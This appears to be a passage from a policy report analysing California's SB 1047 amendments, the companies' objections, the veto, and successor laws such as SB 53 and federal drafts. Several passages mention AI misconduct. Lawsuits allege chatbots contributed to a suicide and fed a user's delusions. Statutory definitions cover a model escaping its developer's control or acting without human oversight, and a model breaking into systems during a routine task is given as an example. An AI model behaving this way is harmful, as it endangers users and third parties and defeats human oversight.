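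Courts have since begun to hear related claims under ordinary law. After her teenage son's suicide, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google, which she said had contributed to the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims against Google, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions.

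The Adams case is closer to the problem SB 1047 addressed, because the victim was not the person using the model. But both cases involve hosted services, whose operators could see the conversations and intervene. A claim against Meta over an altered copy of Llama would be harder to win, because the victim would have to show that publishing the weights was itself careless. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

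## Which objections did the later drafts answer?

The Assembly amended SB 1047 five times between 5 June and 22 August 2024, mostly in response to complaints from opponents. Only the last three drafts came after Sherman's letter to Wiener. The two June drafts had already dealt with some of the trade associations' main complaints, so Meta was objecting to a bill milder in several ways than the one the Senate passed in May.

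### The June and July drafts

In parts of the bill, the phrase "reasonable assurance", which opponents attacked all summer, was a concession to them. To claim the limited duty exemption, a developer at first had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The 5 June draft instead required reasonable assurance and stated that this did not mean certainty. It also based the maximum fine on the cost of the computing used in training, while earlier drafts had used the whole cost of development except labour.

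The same draft added the $100 million cost test. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz hoped the test would make little practical difference. He reasoned that by 2026 someone would already have trained a bigger model than $100 million could buy, so a developer spending that much could have claimed the limited duty exemption anyway. Two weeks later the committee abolished the exemption, which left the cost test as the only relief for such a developer.

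The 20 June draft removed the exemption without replacing it, and also dropped the rule against starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained. These two deletions ended the "catch-22" that the California Chamber of Commerce had described.

Lawmakers needed three attempts to fix the shutdown requirement. The 5 June draft made an exception for standard licences. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described this as an answer to open-source advocates, who worried that only the owner of a closed model could guarantee a full shutdown. The 20 June draft replaced the exception with a simpler rule covering the model and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer could still argue that this phrase applied only to derivatives, so the enrolled text repeated it after "covered model". The enrolled text also required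 developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The June rewrite made developers worse off in one respect. The 5 June draft had counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". That wording gave a developer a good defence whenever its model added little to what an attacker could already do. But the California State Assembly analysis pointed out that it might also excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, since the maker could have stabbed them just as easily with a knife. The committee therefore removed the comparison and excluded only harm from publicly accessible information.

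The 3 July draft restored a little of that defence by excluding harm done by other software to which the model had not materially contributed, but it kept most of the disputed wording. On 19 July the law firm Orrick (2024) described a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations with no minimum cost. Another firm, Foley & Lardner (2024), described a ban on releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. Both provisions changed in August.

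### What lawmakers softened in August

Wiener agreed to many amendments when the Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August, and the legislature printed them four days later. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained them on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. The last changes came on 22 August, and the enrolled bill repeats the definitions from that day's draft word for word.

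The protocol no longer had to provide "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk. It had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take "reasonable care". The enrolled text listed four considerations for judging that care:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models
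- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

None of these factors was conclusive. The June draft had left similar factors to model jury instructions, which the state's Judicial Council could have declined to adopt. With the factors in the statute, Meta could have defended its protocol by showing it was as good as Google's.

The bill only required developers to consider NIST's guidance, although Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described adherence to NIST's safety standards as an element of reasonable care. The bill also kept the term "unreasonable risk". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, defined this as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which would not have helped an engineer decide whether to release a model.

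The change to the testing rules came closest to meeting Sherman's complaint about missing standards. Previously, a developer had to name, before training, specific tests and results that would be "sufficient" to show the model was acceptably safe. After the change, it only had to describe a testing procedure before training and take reasonable care in choosing it. Before release, it had to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative and that a developer may not be able to specify the tests in advance.

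A company can do all this with immature tests, so the amendment dropped the most unrealistic part of the duty. But it did not define how much risk was too much, and it removed the safeguard of a passing standard set in advance.

The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury from the annual certificate and renamed it a "statement of compliance", but left its contents nearly the same. Campus Technology reported that false statements now carried only civil penalties. Calvin wrote more cautiously that the bill created no new criminal liability and that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency applied.

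Opponents had worried about the overhead of a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The August amendments removed the division and gave its three most important jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. They kept the Board of Frontier Models, which the June draft had created to supervise the division, and expanded it from five members to nine. One seat was for someone from the AI industry and one for someone from the open-source community. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, which would probably have excluded a Google or Meta employee who owned the company's shares. Removing the division reduced bureaucracy but left the developers' main duties in place.

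**Enforcement before harm.** The June and July drafts let the attorney general seek a fine for any violation from 2026 onwards. The enrolled text allowed a fine only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. A company would no longer have faced a fine just for skipping its tests. This brought the bill close to how Wiener had described it to Y Combinator in July, when the text was still broader than his description.

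But the enrolled text loosened the limits on court orders. It dropped the June draft's condition that a court could grant an injunction only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat. Calvin said this brought the bill into line with ordinary California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. The amendments also removed deletion and full shutdown from the listed remedies, though a court could still grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate. So the attorney general could still have sued a developer that refused to write a protocol, and might have won an order to write one, but could not have collected a fine unless the refusal caused harm or an imminent threat.

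**"Materially enable".** Until August, a critical harm was one that a model had "caused or enabled". The new wording was "caused or materially enabled", and a new exclusion removed harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The ban on release now applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will", rather than "can", cause or materially enable a critical harm. (The testing clause kept plain "enabling", apparently by oversight, but the definition of critical harm already contained the stricter word.)

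The *Section-By-Section Summary* explained that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. This revived much of the comparison that the committee had deleted in June. Calvin's example was a criminal who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. That example would rarely have helped Meta, because a covered model cost more than $100 million to train and few criminals could afford one. Meta would have had a better defence if another company had already published an equally capable open model, because the attacker could have used that instead.

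### The $10 million floor for fine-tuning

The August amendments also added the cost floor for fine-tuned models. A person who fine-tuned a covered model now counted as a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar figure. The amendments also clarified that earlier fine-tuning by others did not count toward a person's total. Calvin presented both changes as protection for the open-source community.

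At 2024 prices the $10 million floor would have changed nothing, because the computing needed to reach the threshold cost about $30 million. The floor would have mattered if prices had fallen by more than two-thirds or if the agency had lowered the threshold. It would then have guaranteed that a startup could fine-tune Llama for a few thousand dollars without becoming a developer under the bill, however low the agency set the threshold.

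The spending floor did not help Meta. The bill's design leaves the original developer responsible for an altered copy of its model if the person who altered it is not the copy's developer. The floor meant that no agency could ever shift that responsibility to someone who had spent less than $10 million.

The drafters may have accidentally given Meta a loophole, though. They added the same cost condition to the definition of a covered model derivative. In the enrolled text, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50 was neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. At 2024 prices, the definition would have covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost between about $10 million and $30 million.

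This was almost certainly a mistake. Both explanations of the amendment describe the floor as relief for people who fine-tune models, and neither mentions relief for the original developer. The bill also still required developers to test for "post-training modifications", which expressly included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A court could have avoided the absurd result by reading the $10 million as part of the description of the upper limit. Lawyers still found the clause hard to follow. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, reported 3 × 10^25 operations as the minimum for a fine-tuned derivative, but the text sets that number as the maximum.

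### Prices and computing clusters

The August amendments removed the rules on uniform prices after startups and larger companies complained of unintended consequences, according to Calvin. Google gained most clearly from this change because it sold access to both models and computing clusters.

Google's cloud business kept almost all its other duties. In June the committee had changed the question operators had to ask about a customer from whether it intended to "deploy" a covered model to whether it intended to train one. This fits the rule's purpose better, since training a model requires the amount of computing that the rule covers. The committee also replaced an annual check on customers with one each time a customer again used enough computing to train a covered model.

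The enrolled text let operators limit the personal information they collected, for example by accepting a company's contact details instead of an individual's. It also set separate fines for operators, up to $50,000 for a first violation, up to $100,000 for a later one, and up to $10 million in total for related violations. The attorney general could seek these fines without showing harm.

### What became stricter

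The amendments also added burdens. The 5 June draft left outside audits optional in practice, since developers had to use third parties only "as appropriate", but the 20 June draft made them mandatory. The enrolled text then replaced the auditor's certificate with an annual audit, so an auditor could no longer hold up a release, but audits would start in 2026, two years sooner. The state did not have to issue its binding rules for audits until 1 January 2027, so auditors in the first year would have had only their profession's best practices to follow.

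The new duty to publish protocols and audit reports added to developers' burden, though they could redact trade secrets, confidential information and anything whose release would endanger the public.

Another change extended the bill to models that a company used only internally. Foley & Lardner had noted in July that the bill covered "commercial or public" use and was unclear about in-house models. The enrolled text required a developer to assess a covered model's risks before using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Google, for example, would have had to complete this assessment and put safeguards in place before its engineers could write software with an unreleased Gemini model above the threshold.

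Some definitions also became broader. Information now counted as public only if an ordinary person could reasonably get it from a source other than a covered model. Calvin's example was a model that combined obscure virology papers into expert instructions for a biological weapon. That would count as enabling a critical harm even though each paper was public. For models acting on their own, the June draft had covered only serious or violent felonies. The enrolled text covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if it caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The definition of a cyberattack became narrower, because the model now had to carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it.

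In June, the committee had made the ban on releasing dangerous models firmer. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from release, which the committee thought arguably required them only to try, so it changed the wording to "shall not".

### The companies' objections, one by one

The table compares the objections that Google and Meta are known to have made with the enrolled text.

| Objection | Raised by | What changed | Verdict |
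|---|---|---|---|
| California would become a bad place to develop and deploy AI | Both | No perjury penalty, new state office or price lists; fewer fines | Partly answered. The legal risk fell, but most of the duties stayed and some grew |
| The law should govern uses of AI, not development | Both, according to the Carnegie Endowment | Most fines had to wait for harm | Unanswered. Duties still began before training and still depended on computing power |
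| The standards for safety tests did not exist | Meta | Reasonable care; developers recorded specific tests before release instead of naming them before training | Partly answered. Developers could use imperfect tests, but had no agreed limit for an unreasonable risk |
| Developers had disproportionate responsibility for what others did | Meta | The model had to "materially enable" the harm | Partly answered. Trivial contributions no longer counted, but developers still had to guard against misuse |
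| The obligations were unrealistic for open-source developers | Meta | Clearer limit on shutdown; reasonable care for altered copies | Partly answered. Meta did not have to control strangers' copies, but could not release a model if altered copies posed an unreasonable risk |
| Startups would lose the free models they relied on | Meta | $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Unanswered. The floor kept startups free of duties, but gave Meta no new reason to keep publishing weights |
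| State rules would add to fragmentation | Meta | State guidance had to be consistent with federal guidance | Partly answered. Other states could still have written different rules |
| The AI ecosystem would become less safe | Meta | Nothing directly | Unanswered. The quoted part of Sherman's letter gave no reason that lawmakers could have addressed |

The later drafts did not fully answer any of Google's or Meta's recorded objections. Lawmakers did resolve complaints that trade associations, investors and open-source developers had made publicly, such as those about the catch-22, the shutdown of downloaded copies, the perjury penalty and the price lists. Google and Meta may have made some of these complaints too, in parts of their letters that reporters did not quote.

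The companies' objections were also harder to meet. Lawmakers could delete a perjury clause without affecting the rest of the bill, but to satisfy Meta about altered copies, they would have had to exempt models once their weights were public. Both companies also objected to regulating development, which lawmakers could not have resolved without writing a different bill.

### Whose proposals did the August changes follow?

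Anthropic had the most visible influence. The Los Angeles Times reported that Wiener said the amendments took the concerns in Anthropic's July letter into account, and TechRepublic headlined its article *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Anthropic had asked for a shift away from enforcement before harm occurred. The new limit on fines partly met that request, but the attorney general could still act on an imminent threat or seek an injunction.

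Some of the summer's changes had other origins. In June, Wiener promised the Assembly's privacy committee that he would keep working on enforcement, whistleblower protections and the exclusion for public information, and all three had changed by the end of August. The committee had quoted the California Chamber of Commerce at length before changing the exemption and the shutdown rule, so the bill's opponents had influenced the text well before Anthropic wrote. Calvin credited industry, academics and open-source groups for the August amendments without naming any company.

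Neither Google nor Meta appears in these accounts as the source of a change. They may still have had some influence, since the amendments to the testing rules and to the word "enable" match Sherman's complaints quite closely, but other opponents had made the same points.

### Reactions

McKinley endorsed Wiener's description of the bill but called the bill itself hard to "red line and fix." A week later, Meta declined to discuss the amendments, although those on fines and shutdown brought the text closer to Wiener's description. If Meta had mainly objected to the gap between the description and the text, it would have had reason to acknowledge some progress. Its silence better fits an objection to the bill's basic design, though the new text was not yet in print and Meta's lawyers may have been waiting to read it.

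Google does not seem to have commented publicly on the August changes either. TechRepublic listed Google and Meta among large organisations that had "expressed disapproval".

The trade coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce did respond, in its alert to Assembly members on 23 August. It accepted that the amendments had "touched on certain concerns", naming the perjury penalty and the timing of training. It dismissed the rest and said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. This is close to McKinley's remark and suggests that further amendments would not have won the coalition over.

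Parts of the alert described an outdated version of the bill. The coalition quoted the rule on computing clusters with the word "deploy", which the committee had replaced in June. The *Section-By-Section Summary* from the bill's supporters also used the outdated word. The coalition's complaint about an emergency "kill switch" echoed the 5 June wording too. The coalition also complained that cloud companies would have to collect personal data, but did not mention the clause that let them accept corporate contact details instead.

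The coalition also claimed that developers would be liable for any harm from a model built on theirs, whatever other people had done. By then, the bill held developers liable only if they had committed a violation and the model had caused or materially enabled the harm. But the coalition gave a good example, in which a third party fine-tunes a model on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons data that the original developer never used. The original model would provide the ability to use the dangerous knowledge that the third party had added. The word "materially" does not settle whether the developer enabled the result, so a court would have had to decide.

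In the same alert, the coalition asked whether a developer could ever reasonably go ahead if it could not rule out a future catastrophe. A developer could, because the bill prohibited only unreasonable risks. The August amendments had made this slightly less obvious, because when lawmakers removed "reasonable assurance", they also removed the sentence explaining that the phrase did not mean certainty.

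The coalition was right that the amendments left the computing threshold for new models alone.

Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed to be "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. The claim about optics is too strong, because the amendments changed both the attorney general's powers and developers' obligations. They limited fines to cases of harm or imminent threat and moved the specific tests to a later stage. They also extended the bill to in-house models and brought audits forward by two years, which amendments made for show would not have done.

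Wald was more accurate about open source. The fine-tuning floor had no effect at 2024 prices, and the shutdown amendment mainly confirmed what Wiener thought the June text already meant. Researchers got a promise that the state would try to place CalCompute, which was still unfunded, within the University of California. The later drafts softened but kept the duty that open-source developers feared most, which was to guard against what other people might do to a published model.

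Two California Democrats in Congress judged the amendments more generously but still opposed the bill. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that Wiener had made "great improvements", and they singled out the new duty to publish safety documents, one of the burdens the amendments had added. They expected the bill to push developers towards closed models. They also worried that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could influence the rules to protect their own power. If so, Google and Meta might eventually have benefited from the law.

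## Did the veto and the laws that followed adopt the firms' position?

Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 overlapped with Google's and Meta's objections, but he did not accept that California should not regulate AI. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which still regulates the companies that build the largest models.

### The veto message and the two letters

Newsom objected to the bill's focus on size. He wrote that covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was working in a high-risk environment, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. In his view, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

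The complaint about context is close to the argument that the Carnegie Endowment attributed to both companies, that states should regulate uses of AI. The complaint about size is closer to the trade coalition's March 2024 letter, and reporters did not quote either company making it.

These two complaints would lead to different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the state should cover more developers, which neither company wanted, whereas if context matters most, it should regulate hospitals and employers instead of developers. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to deal only with high-risk settings, but his message did not call for that limit. His remark about basic functions was also somewhat unfair to the bill, which would have required testing once, before release.

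Newsom shared Sherman's worry about innovation but did not mention most of Meta's other points, including open-source models, startups and a developer's responsibility for what others do. He came closest to the complaint about missing standards when he called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and wrote that strategies for addressing catastrophic risk were rapidly evolving. He also did not address the liability risks, "kill switches" and checks on cloud customers that the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) raised first.

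Newsom disagreed with opponents who thought the state had no role in regulating AI. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. His position is hard to reconcile with Sherman's complaint about fragmentation, and it contradicts the view of NetChoice and its co-signatories that the harms were entirely theoretical.

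Newsom wanted a law with better evidence behind it and asked a group of experts to propose one. The group included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047 and whose startup World Labs had raised $230 million. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "ironic" to give this job to outspoken opponents. Li answered that if running an AI startup was a conflict of interest, the large companies already involved had one too.

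### What lobbying is on record

Newsom had expressed similar views before Google and Meta wrote their letters, so his agreement with the companies does not show that they persuaded him. At a symposium in May 2024, he warned that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it over-regulated AI, according to Local News Matters (2024). He had also cited competitiveness in opposing restrictions on self-driving trucks, as Politico reported in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024).

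Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, more than any other company or group that quarter. But CalMatters (2024) found that $9.75 million went to two associations that ran ads against bills to make technology platforms pay for news. That left less than $1 million for everything else, and Google listed more than 30 bills without reporting how much it spent on each. Wiener described Google as a leading voice against SB 1047 but said of its lobbying, "It was not a tidal wave of activity." He thought more of the effort went into social media and other online campaigning.

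Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision. The legislature had already voted on the bill, and Newsom was not among the recipients.

Meta spent nearly $366,000 in the same quarter. State filings collected in California Target Book's *SB 1327* (2024) show that Meta listed SB 1047 in each of the first three quarters of 2024, and that it was one of 30 bills listed in the third. Meta also paid the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors $48,000 that quarter for work on seven bills, including SB 1047. The filings don't show how much of this money concerned SB 1047, or whether Meta's lobbyists discussed the bill with the governor's office.

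Newsom was under pressure from many other people. According to Politico, opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, including some whose principals had ties to him. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, campaigned against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, also campaigned against it. If lobbying did change Newsom's mind, Google and Meta may have had little to do with it.

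### What SB 53 requires

Newsom's experts published their report in June 2025, and Wiener then revised a new bill, SB 53, to match it more closely, according to Tech Policy Press. The Senate had approved an early version 37–0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

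The law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. San Francisco Public Press counted five such companies: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

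The framework must address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain harmful acts by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

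The table compares SB 53 with the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also depend on the developer's revenue |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk | The developer's own published framework |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No |
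| Ability to shut models down | Required for copies the developer controlled | Not required |
| Copies altered by others | Developer had to guard against their misuse | No separate duty |
| Outside audits | Annual, from 2026 | Not required |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
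| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computing, 30 percent for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
| Harm needed before a fine | Actual harm or an imminent threat, in most cases | None |

SB 53 is stricter in the last respect because the attorney general can fine Google or Meta simply for failing to publish a framework. But a $1 million fine is very small for either company.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections but narrowed them. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for complaints. SB 1047 would also have protected other employees and contractors.

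### How SB 53 treats the companies' objections

The legislature did not accept that it should regulate only uses. SB 53 applies to developers, selected partly by the number of operations used to train their models, regardless of whether a customer uses the model in a hospital or to answer questions about refunds. It also leaves out small biology models, although lawmakers acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring how models are used and for leaving out small models, but he signed SB 53 with both features. He may have minded them less because SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish information, and a badly drawn threshold does less damage when the duties are light.

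SB 53 did much more to address Sherman's complaint about "standards that don't exist." Each company sets its own thresholds and breaks the law if it departs from them. The Carnegie Endowment described this as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google and others into law.

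The disadvantage is that a company can make compliance easier by promising less. It can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Still, publication may help create the standards Sherman found missing. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that courts could use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care.

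SB 53 also left out most of what Meta disliked about making developers responsible for other people's misuse. Wiener has called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre. SB 53 creates no damages for victims of a catastrophe and no category of derivatives for which the original developer is responsible. It counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If an attacker directed a Llama model step by step to attack a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. Victims can still sue for negligence, because the act does not change existing rights.

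Meta could still be fined over an open release if the release breaks Meta's own promises. If the framework it publishes under SB 53 repeats its 2025 promise to hold back high-risk models, breaking that promise would violate state law.

SB 53 exempts startups more clearly than SB 1047 would have. It defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the company itself has used, rather than by SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, so a startup that adapts a very large Llama model with a few rented chips is not a frontier developer.

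On fragmentation, SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on the same subject and lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. When he signed it, Newsom wrote that California would need to align its law with any national standards at least as protective, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). But New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, and New York's will require incident reports within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Sherman was right to expect differing rules, although the three laws have much in common.

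It isn't clear how much of this the companies themselves obtained. San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers removed the requirement for outside audits from SB 53 in its final weeks and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener's office attributed the amendments to discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics, but could not tell the newspaper who had asked for which change. Wiener also talked with TechNet, a trade association whose members included Google and Meta.

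### What the companies have said about state laws since

Before Newsom signed SB 53, Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan said the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation. He called the bill "a step in that direction" but said it could be improved. TechCrunch reported his remarks in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. After the signing, another Meta spokesperson, Christopher Sgro, called the law "a positive step", according to Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). San Francisco Public Press reported that Google took no public position.

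Meta's change of tone is consistent with its 2024 letter, since SB 53 lacks the duties that Sherman had criticised most. Meta also gave up little by praising the bill, because Newsom had hinted the week before that he would sign it and opposing it by then would have gained Meta little.

Several trade groups did oppose SB 53. Gizmodo named the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, both of which had Google and Meta as members. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* named TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. As in 2024, the groups' opposition is weak evidence of what either company thought.

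Google and Meta were more direct about state regulation in general. *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025), a New York Times story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reports that both companies had warned that state laws would burden AI companies too heavily and had pushed for a federal law to block, or pre-empt, those laws.

In its March 2025 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, Google had asked for federal pre-emption of state laws on frontier models. It also argued that a model's developer often cannot see or control how other companies use the model, and so should not be responsible for their misuse. Reporters had quoted nothing from Google on this subject in 2024. The comments show that by 2025, at least, Google shared Meta's main objection to liability, even though Google keeps its strongest models on its own servers.

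In August 2025, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also pledged a total of $200 million to two super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The next month, while SB 53 was awaiting Newsom's decision, Meta launched another super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project. Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland would not say whether the company opposed any particular bill on Newsom's desk, but said states had proposed many poorly crafted bills, according to ArcaMax.

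The companies also lobbied in individual states. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York spending on bills such as the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In California, Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in 2025 and Meta nearly $5 million, according to the Daily Journal, with large increases in the second half of the year.

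The bills that both companies listed in California included AB 1064, which would have restricted children's use of companion chatbots. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists to fight her in the last week of the session. Newsom vetoed the bill. AB 1064 would have regulated a particular use of AI, which the companies had seemed to recommend when they argued against SB 1047. Listing a bill doesn't prove that a company opposed it, but in 2024 Google and Meta had lobbied against another bill that regulated uses of AI, Bauer-Kahan's discrimination bill.

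### Federal proposals

Pre-emption once looked like a way to reduce regulation, because Congress had no comparable law to replace the states', but recent proposals would pair it with federal requirements for AI companies. A bipartisan House draft would stop states from regulating the development of models for three years, but would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

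That Senate draft would give Google and Meta the single set of rules they have asked for, but it would also let a federal official block a release, overruling the developer's judgement. SB 1047 would not have given officials that power.

Three later proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would each let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had passed by early December 2026.

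The SAFE AI Act would also bring back developer liability, making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. "Unintended actions" seems to describe a model doing something nobody asked for, such as breaking into a computer system during a routine task. It fits less well when a criminal uses an altered Llama model to attack a power grid. So the draft may not cover the harm that worried Sherman most, though its final wording could change that.

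Google and Meta do not seem to have taken public positions on these three proposals. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported a call for a slowdown in AI development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). This does not show that Google supports a bill, because Hassabis endorsed the idea of going more slowly, and Amodei did not set out the legislation he had in mind until November. Google can also take a different view from Hassabis, as Meta did from LeCun in tone if not in substance.

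### Does Meta still publish its strongest models?

Sherman predicted that SB 1047 would discourage the release of open models like Llama. Meta became more closed with its models even though the bill never took effect.

In April 2025 Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models but held back a much larger one, Behemoth, which it said was still in training. By Meta's figures, Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to roughly 5.2 × 10^25 operations, about half of SB 1047's threshold. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. It did not publish the weights but said it hoped to open later versions.

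Zuckerberg had explained the change in July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. On a call with investors the same day, he added that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use and that sharing them might mainly help Meta's competitors.

None of these reasons depends on California law. Zuckerberg stated them two months before Newsom signed SB 53, which doesn't restrict the publication of weights. In April 2024, before Sherman's letter, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop open-sourcing its models if it no longer considered that responsible.

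This doesn't prove Sherman wrong, because SB 1047 might have made Meta close its models sooner or more completely. But it weakens his argument that vetoing the bill would protect startups that relied on Meta's free models, since they lost access to Meta's best model even though the bill was vetoed. Had SB 1047 been in force in April 2026, many people would have mistakenly blamed it for a decision that Meta had its own reasons to make.

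Ion Stoica's prediction that Americans would soon be using Chinese open models has a similar problem. The best open-weight models were Chinese by 2026, but SB 1047 can't have been the cause because it was vetoed. Three of the six leading open models already came from China in August 2024, before the veto, according to a ranking method that Stoica helped devise.

### Did AI development leave California?

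Google warned that SB 1047 would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop and deploy AI, and Meta said it would push companies out. The effects of SB 53 can provide only indirect evidence of whether those warnings were right.

The favorable figures in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) cannot show what SB 53 did, because they all predate the law. In 2024, California had 15.7 percent of American job postings in AI, and the Bay Area received more than half of global venture capital for AI startups. California also had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, the same count Newsom had used in his veto message a year earlier.

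Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic still had their headquarters in the Bay Area in late 2026. The fifth company, xAI, became part of Texas-based SpaceX in February 2026, but Elon Musk, who controlled both, gave his plans for data centres in space as the reason for the merger.

The location of data centres is a poor measure, since companies look for cheap land and plentiful electricity. Meta chose Louisiana for its largest data centre in December 2024, when California had no frontier AI law. Building outside California would not have exempted Meta from SB 53 either, because the act's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where training takes place.

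There has been no visible exodus of companies from California, but SB 53 gave them little reason to leave, because publishing a framework costs much less than an annual audit and far less than withholding a model. They might have reacted differently to SB 1047, which would have required audits and banned dangerous releases. Google's comparison with other jurisdictions is also harder to test now that New York and Illinois have similar laws, because California stands out less than it would have in 2024.
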